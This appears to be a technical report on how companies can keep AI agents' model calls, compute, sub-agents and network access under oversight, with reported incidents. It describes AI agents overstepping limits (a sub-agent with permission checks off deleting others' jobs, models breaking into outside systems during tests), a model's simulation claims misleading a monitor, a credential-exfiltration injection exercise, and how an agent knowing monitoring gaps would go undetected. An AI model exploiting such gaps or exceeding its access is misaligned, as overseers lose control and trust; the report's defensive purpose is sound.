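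Providers build in some limits. Anthropic's web fetch tool can open only URLs that have already appeared in the conversation, which makes it harder for a misled model to leak confidential data by putting it in a URL it makes up. Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains and suggests restricting the tool to known domains, limiting the number of fetches or turning the tool off. The tool has no fetch limit by default.

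The domain list and the fetch limit are optional fields in the request. They work well when a trusted application writes the request and the concern is a web page misleading the model. They give little protection when an agent writes its own script to call the API, because the agent can leave them out. The gateway therefore has to insert the limits or reject requests that lack them. It has to control other features that the provider runs in the same way. Ideally, it would refuse any request containing a tool that the company has not approved.

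This can conflict with the convenience of gateways. Anthropic advertises that its gateway forwards the request fields Claude Code sends without requiring administrators to maintain a list of them. New features therefore keep working, but they may reach agents before a security team has considered them. The gateway already passes web search through to most of the providers it supports. Administrators can disable search in Claude Desktop, but that setting does not apply to other programs that call the gateway.

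A company that needs search can run it itself. Anthropic notes that a gateway built on LiteLLM, a widely used proxy for model APIs, can intercept the model's search request, run the search and return the results. The company could then apply its own rules and keep the queries. Customers can also point Claude Desktop at a search server inside their network. Claude Desktop's session records include each search the model makes, but they include the query text only if an administrator has enabled it.

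### Settings on a company's own inference server

Some companies run the model behind the gateway themselves, which lets them turn off risky features in the model server. One common server is vLLM, open-source software that loads a model and answers requests to it. vLLM's official guide, *Security*, covers several settings relevant to these problems.

- **Downloads.** A request can tell the server to fetch an image or recording from a web address. Unless the operator restricts the domains, the server might fetch from internal systems that the caller has no right to reach. The guide recommends a list of allowed domains and suggests turning off redirects, which could lead from an allowed site to a forbidden one.
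- **Tools.** The server connects to no tools by default. If an operator turns on the demonstration tools, one of them runs code written by the model in a container that is not cut off from the network. The operator can leave that tool out or replace it with a more tightly isolated one.
- **Access.** The server's API key protects the main paths but not every path, and some of the unprotected ones can run the model. The remedy is a reverse proxy, a server that sits in front and forwards only approved kinds of request. It can also add its own authentication and logging.
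- **Volume.** One request can ask for up to 16,384 separate answers by default. A gateway that counted only requests would badly underestimate how much work an agent was getting done. For public servers, the guide suggests a limit such as 64 or 128.

These settings protect the gateway's record only if agents cannot reach the server directly. A firewall should accept model calls only from the gateway, and it should also cover the server's optional second interface, which has no authentication.

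### What the provider can see and do

When a call bypasses the gateway, only the outside provider that runs the model is sure to receive the text. That provider may not be the company that made the model. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic's gateway sends nothing to Anthropic, which may then have no record of the request.

Account verification helps a provider find out who is responsible for an account, but it is much less useful for finding out who or what is using it. If the login-test agent uses the product's key, the provider sees a verified customer making an ordinary request. The provider would see the same thing if the agent used a key stolen from another company.

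Abuse monitoring depends on what the text of a request reveals. A provider can notice a request to write malicious software, whoever sends it. It has little reason to flag a request to improve a plan for editing files, because it can't know that the agent was forbidden to touch them. The agent's operator knows about the restriction but doesn't see the request.

When a whole company shares one credential through a gateway, the provider sees only the combined traffic of all its developers and agents. If the provider flags a call, the company has to work out which agent made it. That is easy if the gateway saved the prompts, but if it logged only times, models and token counts, it may be impossible during a busy hour. Separate credentials for each team or type of agent would narrow the search and let the company revoke one without stopping everyone else's work.

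A leaked key looks valid to the provider until someone reports it or its use changes noticeably. A sudden rise in volume or calls from an unfamiliar network might alert the provider, but a few calls from the developer's usual machine would not. GitHub also scans public code for keys and notifies participating providers, which can then revoke them. For search keys that customers install on every device, Anthropic recommends spending caps and regular replacement, or a separate key for each user. The same precautions suit model keys, though a spending cap will not stop an agent that needs only one answer from the model.

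Providers could also help by sharing information with each other. If an agent divides a task between two services, each provider sees only its own part, and neither part may look suspicious. Sharing customers' prompts would raise confidentiality problems, but providers could more easily exchange narrower information, such as a warning that a key has leaked or a description of how a service is being abused. Even then, a provider that spots misuse will normally contact the account's owner. If the agent used somebody else's key, the warning goes to the key's owner, and the agent's overseers may never hear of it.

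## Models run on local machines, clusters or rented hardware

Running an open-weight model on the developer's own machine creates no provider log and often no network traffic. In the login-test project, a script could load a model file from disk and prompt the model directly, or send the prompt to a model server at a local address. Either way, the prompt and the response stay on the machine.

Many developers want to run models on their own machines. *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local* (Meswani, 2026) presents Microsoft software that connects a model on the developer's own graphics card to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The code never leaves the machine, and the assistant keeps working without an internet connection. Overseers therefore can't treat every local model as evidence of misconduct, and they need a way to tell approved models from unapproved ones.

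### Traces on the machine

A local model's weights usually fill several gigabytes of disk. If someone downloaded them recently, the firewall log will include a large transfer; a 4 GB file takes more than five minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. A running model holds its weights in memory, and whenever it generates text, it keeps the processor busy, or the accelerator (a graphics card or similar chip suited to running models) if the machine has one. The operating system can also list any background process or scheduled job that would keep the model running after the session.

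A reviewer could learn from these traces that a model ran and for how long, but not what the agent asked it. Other programs can also leave similar traces. A database can use as much memory as a small model, and a video editor can keep a graphics card just as busy. Comparing the host log with the harness log helps. For example, if a test run that normally needs 1 GB of memory suddenly needs 5 GB, someone should find out why.

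A company that allows local models can save their prompts and answers, as it would at a gateway, by running one approved model server outside the agent's sandbox. It can then forbid any other model from running inside the sandbox. Whether it can enforce that rule depends largely on the size of the model.

### The arithmetic of memory and speed

The memory that a model's weights need is the number of parameters times the bits that store each one, divided by 8 to convert bits to bytes:

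memory in bytes = parameters × bits ÷ 8

Developers often compress a model from 16 bits per parameter to 4 for local use, with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 GB and fits on an ordinary laptop, while one with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB and is too large.

Real files are somewhat larger. The formula gives 13.5 GB for Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but Meswani reports about 18 GB for Microsoft's 4-bit version. The text the model is processing also takes up memory. On a graphics card with 24 GB, Microsoft's version can handle about 64,000 tokens at once. The model's maximum of 262,000 tokens requires a card with at least 32 GB.

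Speed depends on how fast the machine can read its memory. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so the machine has to read all the weights each time. When the model serves one user, this reading usually takes longer than the calculation, which sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

A 4 GB model can generate at most about 12 tokens a second on a computer with a memory bandwidth of 50 GB per second, which is modest for a desktop. That is faster than most people read. A graphics card with 1,000 GB per second would raise the limit to 250 tokens a second.

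A server can raise its total output above this ceiling by answering several requests during the same pass through the weights. Microsoft also uses speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. If each pass yields three tokens on average, the ceiling roughly triples.

Mixture-of-experts models divide many of their parameters into groups, called experts, and use only a few groups for each token. The machine has to store every parameter but reads only the ones in use, so the memory needed depends on the total number of parameters, while speed depends on the number used per token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes a model with 276 billion parameters that uses 12 billion per token and performs about as well as the company's earlier Inkling, which has 975 billion and uses 41 billion.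 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is larger still. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* calculates that its weights take 5.56 TB at 16 bits, enough to fill about 70 accelerators with 80 GB each.

The figures below apply the two formulas at 4 bits per parameter and 50 GB per second, assuming the machine has enough memory to hold the model.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Weights | Highest speed (tokens per second) |
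|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 8 billion | 8 billion | 4 GB | 12.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (dense) | 27 billion | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 3.7 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 3.1 billion | 13 GB | 18–32 |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | 12 billion | 138 GB | 8.3 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | 488 GB | 2.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 1,390 GB | 1.0 |

Inkling 2 Mini's speed is given as a range because the model runs half of its layers three times for each token, and the speed depends on whether the machine has to read the repeated layers again. The model uses 3.1 billion distinct parameters per token, or 5.4 billion with the repeats (Artificial Analysis, *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer*, 2026). Even at the low end, it is about five times as fast as Qwen3.8-27B in almost the same amount of memory. An agent could use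 it at a practical speed without an accelerator.

### What a sandbox limit can keep out

Memory and accelerator limits can keep large models out of a sandbox, but not small ones. Suppose the employer gives the login-test agent a sandbox with 8 GB of memory and no accelerator. With weights stored at 4 bits, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Mini would not fit, but an 8-billion-parameter model would, and it could write a 600-token answer in about 50 seconds. Cutting the memory to 2 GB would exclude that model too, but a 3-billion-parameter model needs only 1.5 GB. With 2 GB, the login test itself might fail, because it may have to run a browser and a database.

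The employer should limit storage as well as memory, because some software can leave part of a model on disk and read it when needed. This is very slow, but it weakens a limit on memory alone.

Removing accelerators mainly makes long tasks impractical. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Inkling 2 Mini wrote about 152,000 tokens per task. At the speeds in the table, that would take 1.3 to 2.3 hours, compared with nine minutes on the hosted version. A sandbox that shuts down after 30 minutes would cut off such a task, but the model would still have time to answer a short question.

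A limit that works this year may not work next year. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that a single high-end gaming graphics card could run models that matched the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. Still, the trend means employers have to keep testing which models can run within their limits.

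### How capable open-weight models are

The largest open-weight models are only months behind the best proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open-weight model's score on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind when their weights came out.

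Other broad measures give similar results. In May, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

The gap looks wider on tests that developers cannot train for. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, the skill that matters most if an agent seeks help getting around controls. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported this estimate alongside the institute's earlier figure of six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months. The two groups used different tests and models,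 so their figures don't show whether the gap has since widened.

Few people could run the strongest of these models at home. Moonshot AI's download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or 1.4 TB at 4 bits per parameter. An agent would need a cluster or rented hardware to run it, and could run only much weaker models on an ordinary workstation.

How much weaker small models are depends on the task. Artificial Analysis gives Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8-27B 20 points each on its Intelligence Index, compared with 28 for OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-6 Luna. The larger Inkling 2 Small scored 31 (Artificial Analysis, *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small*, 2026), but its weights were not yet public at launch. Small models do well on some coding tests. Meswani cites a published score of 61.7 for Qwen3.8-27B on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark.

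Developers who use small models for real work disagree about how well they perform. Boykis (2026), in *Running local models is good now*, ran a coding agent on a 2022 Mac with 64 GB of memory and estimated its accuracy and speed at about 75% of a frontier model's, a personal impression based on tasks such as splitting one script into several modules and writing tests. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, also found local models useful but would not trust them unsupervised, because they fell into endless loops and made things up, especially when compressed to fit a consumer graphics card. Both articles were written in June, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they discuss.

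A small model of this kind might be good enough for a short script, but it would be a poor choice for running an operation unattended for weeks. The agent could check and correct the small model's answers, but some of that work would then appear in the logged session.

### An AI developer's own cluster

Memory limits give little protection inside an AI company, whose cluster already holds powerful weights and the accelerators to run them. Agents also have legitimate reasons to use the cluster. Anthropic reported in February that it used Claude Opus 4.6 for research and model training, with and without human operators. A rogue internal deployment might look like any of the thousands of other jobs, so the company has to be able to match every job to work that someone authorised.

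A cluster's scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, records which account submitted each job, so agents first need identities separate from those of employees, as they do at a gateway. The company should link each identity to the agent's session and to a responsible person, and any jobs that the agent's jobs start should carry the same identity. Staff can then find everything an agent started and stop it all at once.

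Quotas use this identity to cap how many accelerators an agent can occupy. An agent limited to eight accelerators with 80 GB each would have 640 GB in total, which is too little to load Kimi K3 even at 4 bits but enough to load Inkling. The cap has to apply to all the agent's jobs together, or the agent could exceed it by submitting several small ones.

A quota does not limit how long a job runs, but the scheduler can end every agent's job after a fixed time, such as 24 hours, unless a person who knows the project approves an extension. The limit should apply to a job's total running time across restarts. Otherwise, a job that restarts every 23 hours would never need approval. Reviewers also need to see what the job is for.

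Restricting access to the weights is probably the most valuable of these measures, because an agent has little use for accelerators without a model to run. Most agents only need answers from a model, so the company can let them send requests to an approved inference service and allow only that service to read the weights. Some research, such as retraining a model or examining its internals, requires direct access. The company can let those jobs read one model for a limited time, and the storage system can log each read. The company also has to control which outside models enter the cluster, because an agent that can't read the company's weights could still use an open-weight model stored there.

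Finally, the company can compare the accelerator hours it used with the hours it authorised. A cluster of 1,000 accelerators has 24,000 hours available each day. Suppose approved jobs account for 21,500 of them, idle time for 1,800 and maintenance for 500. That leaves 200 hours unexplained, equivalent to about eight accelerators running all day. The usage figures should come from the hardware and not only from the scheduler, which has no record of work that someone started without it.

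The more accurate this comparison is, the smaller the deployment it can reveal. If the figures are uncertain by 1%, or 240 hours a day, ten accelerators could run all day unnoticed. One copy of Kimi K3 at 4 bits needs at least 18 accelerators with 80 GB each, so it should be detectable. On a cluster ten times as large, the same 1% would hide five copies. Comparing hours for each team rather than the whole cluster keeps the uncertainty smaller.

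The company also can't use recorded hours to detect an agent misusing an approved model server, because the server is running anyway and extra requests may barely change its hours. To find these requests, the company has to compare the tokens each identity used with the work it was doing. An approved training job could similarly use some of its accelerators for something else, and the only sign might be that training is slower than it should be on that hardware.

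### Rented hardware

An agent can rent a machine if it has an account with a cloud company and a way to pay. The login-test agent may have both, because developers often give agents cloud credentials to deploy finished software. If it rents a machine with those credentials, the cloud company logs the machine and bills the employer, but somebody has to notice the log entry or the charge. A machine that costs 20 cents an hour adds $144 to the bill over 30 days. If the employer normally spends $100,000 a month, that is an increase of 0.14%, far too small to trigger most spending alerts.

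Checking the list of machines works better than checking the total. The employer can make agents request machines through a service that labels each machine with the agent's session and an end date, and can automatically shut down any unlabeled machine. The employer also has to remove the agents' permission to create machines directly.

If the agent rents from an account that the employer does not control, the employer receives no bill and has no list of machines to check. The cloud company knows which account rented the machine, how the customer paid and when the machine ran, but it does not usually inspect what customers do inside their machines. It may ask for only contact details and a working payment method to open an ordinary account, though it may ask more questions about large orders of accelerators. US companies also have to comply with sanctions and export controls.

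In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024). The law firm Blank Rome compares this to the know-your-customer information that banks keep. Cloud companies would also have to report foreign customers known to be training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and the department could restrict access for certain people or countries. The proposal defined cloud services broadly, including proxy services and content delivery networks, which store copies of web content close to users (Slack, Duffy and colleagues, *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*).

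The rule does not appear to have taken effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a later article by VOVE ID, still describes the final rule as unpublished and says companies would have a year to comply once it appeared. VOVE ID sells identity checks, so it has an interest in the subject. The article also reports that by January 2026 the department had separately made customer checks a condition of export licences for advanced AI chips.

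The proposal has also lost part of its legal basis. It rested on a 2021 executive order about cyberattacks and on parts of President Biden's later order on AI, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025.

Even if it were in force, the rule would do little to stop an agent from renting a machine. It would require identity checks only for foreign customers, and its reports would cover training large models, not running existing ones. Identity checks by cloud companies, like those by model providers, would also fail to expose an agent that uses its employer's account or a stolen one. Cloud companies are more likely to catch this misuse by watching for sudden changes in how a customer uses an account, such as a first order for accelerators from an account that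 has only hosted a website.

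## Sub-agents and tools missing from the record

Agents running on approved models and machines can also do work that is never recorded and so never reaches a reviewer, even when the company controls its keys, network and accelerators. This usually happens because someone set up logging for one way of starting an agent, and people later began using another.

### How ordinary use opens gaps

Suppose the login-test agent gives part of its task to a sub-agent. If the harness has a built-in way of starting sub-agents, it can pass on the session's identifier, permission rules and logging settings, and save the sub-agent's transcript with the parent's. But the agent can also start a sub-agent by running a command, as it would start any other program. The harness then logs the command and whatever the program prints. The sub-agent's reasoning and tool calls go wherever that program's settings send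 them, perhaps to a temporary folder that is deleted with the sandbox.

Permission checks can disappear in the same way, because the new program's own settings determine which actions need approval. Developers often turn off approval requests for automated agents, since nobody is there to answer them. If sub-agents inherit that setting by default, a closely supervised agent can hand risky work to an unsupervised one.

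Every sub-agent needs a model, so the model service is a good place to record calls from sub-agents, however they were started. The company can then compare that record with the harness logs. If the service answered 10,000 calls from a team in one day and the team's harness logs contain only 9,600, something outside the harness made the other 400. The comparison shows roughly how many calls are missing from the logs, but staff still have to find out what made them.

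Tool servers create a different problem, because they can take actions that the harness doesn't log. The company might have an internal service that runs browser tests for agents. The harness logs the request and the answer, such as "login failed at step three", but the service may also have opened a database of test accounts and asked a model to interpret a screenshot. If the service keeps a log at all, it probably belongs to another team. That team may delete it after a week and may record every action under the service's own account. To connect the two records, the harness has to send an identifier with each request, and the tool server has to save it with every action and pass it on to any service it calls. The company can keep tools that don't do this away from agents with sensitive access.

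Old settings are harder to find, because people forget that they are there. At Anthropic, the filters that block dangerous biology requests were off for traffic from contractors who give feedback on its models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, the latter figure according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to thezvi, the traffic carried a label that marked it as internal use. The blog ai.rud.is reports in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the setting also turned off the log of what the filters flagged. Staff who checked that log would have seen no alerts, just as they would if the filters were working and nobody was misusing the models.

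Anthropic did have transcripts of the exchanges, so it later ran a classifier over them. The classifier flagged 62 transcripts that weren't deliberate safety tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. A company can find this sort of failure sooner if it regularly tests every route with a harmless request that should trigger the filter. If no alert arrives, the filter or its log is off. Staff can test monitoring similarly by starting a test sub-agent through each method employees use and checking that its transcript reaches the monitor.

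A company may also deliberately exempt some employees from logging, for example to keep details of a security investigation out of a log that many colleagues can read. The exemption extends to any agents run by those employees, who often have access to the most sensitive systems. The company could protect the material without the exemption by storing these logs separately, having an automated monitor read them all, and limiting who can open the cases it flags.

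### Anthropic's unmonitored sub-agents

In section 5.2.5 of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a case in which a sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs. An employee whose AI use was exempt from logging and after-the-fact monitoring had given an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The task involved starting more agents, and because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started them with their permission checks switched off. These sub-agents were not logged or monitored either.

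Anthropic discovered the agents because of the deletion and shut them down. According to ai.rud.is, the company thinks the agent meant to remove just the jobs it had started and deleted others by accident, but acknowledges that it can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

A mistake is the most plausible explanation. Mythos Preview had made the same kind of mistake on two other occasions, when the monitor did have a record. Even without a transcript, a cluster's scheduler can normally show which account deleted which jobs and when, but only the transcript could show whether the sub-agent thought the jobs were its own.

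Less visible misconduct by the same sub-agents might never have been discovered. When an agent deletes jobs, the jobs' owners are likely to notice that their work has stopped. If a sub-agent had copied a file or made a few hundred extra model calls, nobody would have noticed anything missing. Companies are therefore likely to learn of a gap when an agent does obvious damage through it, so the number of reported cases is a poor guide to the number of gaps.

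Anthropic has since added blocking controls that it believes would very likely have stopped the agent from bypassing the permission checks. This is the most useful of the repairs because it doesn't rely on anyone reading a log in time. Cluster operators can add a second barrier by giving each agent an identity with rights over only its own jobs, so that the scheduler rejects any attempt to delete someone else's.

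Anthropic had not fully repaired the monitoring when it published the report. thezvi quotes the company as saying that its after-the-fact monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" within clusters that hold very sensitive resources, though it was working on this. When Anthropic announced wider monitoring on August 31, it did not give a percentage or say whether the extension included these clusters.

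Anthropic's planned controls for internal inference could have stopped the sub-agents at their first model call if the model service had been able to detect that they lacked permission checks. A label in the request would not prove that an agent has these checks, because any program can add one. The company could instead have a trusted program start every agent, turn on its logging and permission checks, and only then give it a short-lived credential. A sub-agent started any other way would have no credential of its own, but the company would also have to stop it from using its parent's.

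Anthropic began some related work in April, before it published the case. It retired old infrastructure settings and shared internal services, required its services to verify each other's identity, and expanded monitoring of its host machines so that staff could see unexpected behaviour as it happened. It also uses an automated reviewer to check changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. Such a reviewer could catch an outdated instruction in that code, but not one in an employee's personal settings file.

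### Searching the old transcripts

Anthropic was better placed to investigate its cybersecurity tests because it had transcripts to search. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* says that Anthropic began a review after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts and on July 30 reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. thezvi overstates the finding by citing 141,006 occasions of open internet access. Anthropic says only that it believed Claude could have reached the internet in these transcripts.

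Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most tests it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find incidents this rare. The three incidents came from six test runs. If each run had one transcript, a random 10% sample of the 141,000 transcripts would have missed all six about 53% of the time (0.9^6), and a 1% sample would have missed them about 94% of the time.

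The first search was incomplete too, because it missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes this to the company's reliance on AI agents for the search, which it chose because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Anthropic came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. They showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026, which brought the number of incidents to four.

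That incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had already criticised Anthropic over a shorter delay. Anthropic had earlier said that the first incident took place in April, and on that basis the office wrote that the incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. The office also saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

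Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as those from training environments, sub-agent logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

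The search provides good evidence that Anthropic's saved transcripts contain few similar incidents, but weaker evidence about other kinds of misconduct. The first scan would have discarded a transcript in which an agent misused an internal system without contacting a public address. The search found the four known cases again, which shows that it can detect incidents like them, but Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like when it designed the search. The search also covered sub-agent logs, but it could not cover sub-agents that had left none, like those in the job-deletion case.

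A search also depends on how long a company keeps its records. A 30-day limit on test transcripts would have erased the record of the January incident long before August. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving toward keeping customers' data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because a series of harmless-looking requests can add up to an attack. Anthropic says it caught several attacks that used stolen accounts or keys only by comparing many requests over time. Customers who chose to have nothing stored may object, because their confidential data would stay on Anthropic's servers.

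Anthropic also tested whether its current monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new real-time monitors reliably detected the behaviour, and the automatic classifier in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. Its new after-the-fact monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, caught two but missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most concerning. The model's insistence that it was in a simulation led the monitor to classify the incident as causing no real harm.

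Anthropic had made a similar error. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had said they believed the targets were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool results without the preceding conversation, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. A second monitor that is given an agent's actions and their results, but not its explanations, may therefore help.

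### What a small gap does to the odds

The chance of catching misconduct depends on both coverage and detection. Suppose 95% of an agent's activity reaches a monitor, and the monitor detects 80% of the misconduct it receives. If misconduct is equally likely anywhere in the agent's activity, the monitor catches

0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, or 76%.

If the agent knows which 5% goes unrecorded and misbehaves only there, the monitor catches none of it. If the agent has only a partial idea of where the gap is and guesses right half the time, half of its misconduct reaches the monitor, which catches 80% of that half, or 40% of the total.

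| Coverage | Detection | Misconduct spread at random | Agent finds the gap half the time | Agent knows the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 76% | 40% | 0% |
| 95% | 90% | 85.5% | 45% | 0% |
| 99% | 80% | 79.2% | 40% | 0% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | No gap to find | No gap to find |

If misconduct is random, improving the monitor helps more than widening its coverage. Raising detection to 90% increases the share of misconduct caught by 9.5 percentage points, while raising coverage to 99% increases it by only 3.2. Neither helps if an agent knows about the gap and can use it, because the monitor catches nothing the agent does there. Shrinking the gap from 5% to 1% may still make it harder to find, or too small for the work the agent wants to do there.

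Repeated attempts widen the difference. If an agent misbehaves three times at random, and each attempt has an independent 76% chance of detection, the probability that the monitor catches at least one is 1 − 0.24^3, or 98.6%. The probability is 78.4% for the agent that guesses right half the time, and it stays at zero for the one that knows the gap. Anthropic argues that it would catch a misaligned model because the model would need several attempts. This argument is therefore strong only if the model can't reliably tell which of its actions go unmonitored.

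This gives a company a reason to keep the details of its gaps secret. Anthropic describes specific weaknesses in its monitoring only in the unredacted version of its August report, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Secrecy can delay an agent's discovery of the gaps, but an agent working inside the company may be able to read the code or settings that determine what the monitor receives. The company can limit agents' access to that code and those settings, and it should first close the gaps that give an agent the most useful access, even if they account for little traffic.

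Detection also has several stages, and published figures often cover only one. A later filter may discard what the monitor flags, as probably happened with Mythos Preview's two accidental deletions. In the example above, if the filter passed on only 70% of the misconduct the monitor flagged, the share reaching a person would fall from 76% to about 53%. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* finds that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts, which imitate misconduct, but not how often those transcripts get through the later filters to a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript employees have independently flagged. GovAI thinks this reveals little, because employees may notice only the obvious cases.

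About half of the tokens from Anthropic's agent harnesses reach its more thorough monitor at some point, but the company checks only 0.02% of some other kinds of internal traffic, and not consistently. A single average would hide this difference. It would be more informative to publish monitoring coverage for each category of traffic, along with what agents in that category can do.

### What outside reviewers have found

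In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models' abilities were still limited and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

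Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. This makes their agreement on the overall risk a poor argument for relying on the monitoring. If the risk is low mostly because models can't yet carry out a complicated covert plan, it could rise with the next model even if the monitoring stayed the same.

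Jurkovic and colleagues based this fairly light review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it. METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. The reviewers could judge whether the evidence in the report supported its conclusions, but they did not independently check the monitoring system. By September 9, Anthropic had separately agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of the cybersecurity incidents, initially for eight weeks.

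Testing internal monitoring directly can reveal more than reviewing documents. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that three weeks of such testing at OpenAI uncovered several previously unknown weaknesses.

The public can check much less. Anthropic's August report included a review by Claude, which had read the account of an incident that the company redacted in full. The Next Web reports that Claude judged the incident important and said Anthropic could publish it in some form. According to thezvi, the incident appears in the section on evaluations of after-the-fact monitoring, so it may bear directly on how well that monitoring works. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, can request an outside review of the risk reports but had not done so when the August report came out.

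### Legal duties on internal use

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, covers the risks of a developer's internal use of its own models. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

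The Act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Anthropic's job-deletion case would probably not qualify, since the company believes it was a mistake and has no evidence of deception. Anthropic's risk reports are also not meant to satisfy the Act in full, as the company wrote in February that it handles the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks.

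Companies can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories agree to assess the risk of losing control of a model and to protect unreleased weights against insider threats, including a model that tries to copy itself out. The chapter lists sandboxes among the protections. Neither SB 53 nor the code sets a minimum share of internal agent activity that a company has to log or monitor.

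## Controlling where an agent's network traffic can go

A limit on network destinations can keep an agent away from outside compute even when nobody is reading the logs, and it also works when the model detects no problem with its instructions. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude sent the machine's cloud credentials to an outside address. The model's own safeguards look for actions the user did not request, so they did not catch a transfer that was part of the user's prompt. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have helped, namely egress control to block the transfer and file restrictions to keep the credentials out of reach.

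NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists egress control as one of three mandatory controls for agents that run code. The other two stop an agent from writing files outside its working folder and from changing configuration files anywhere. They also help protect egress control, because an agent that can edit its own settings may be able to run programs outside the sandbox.

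### Building the restriction

The safest starting point is to refuse all outgoing traffic, a policy called default deny. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the cloud version of Codex has full internet access while its setup scripts run, but by default has none once the agent takes over. This can work for many tasks, because the setup script can download what the project needs in advance. The employer should keep agents from editing that script, since it runs with full internet access.

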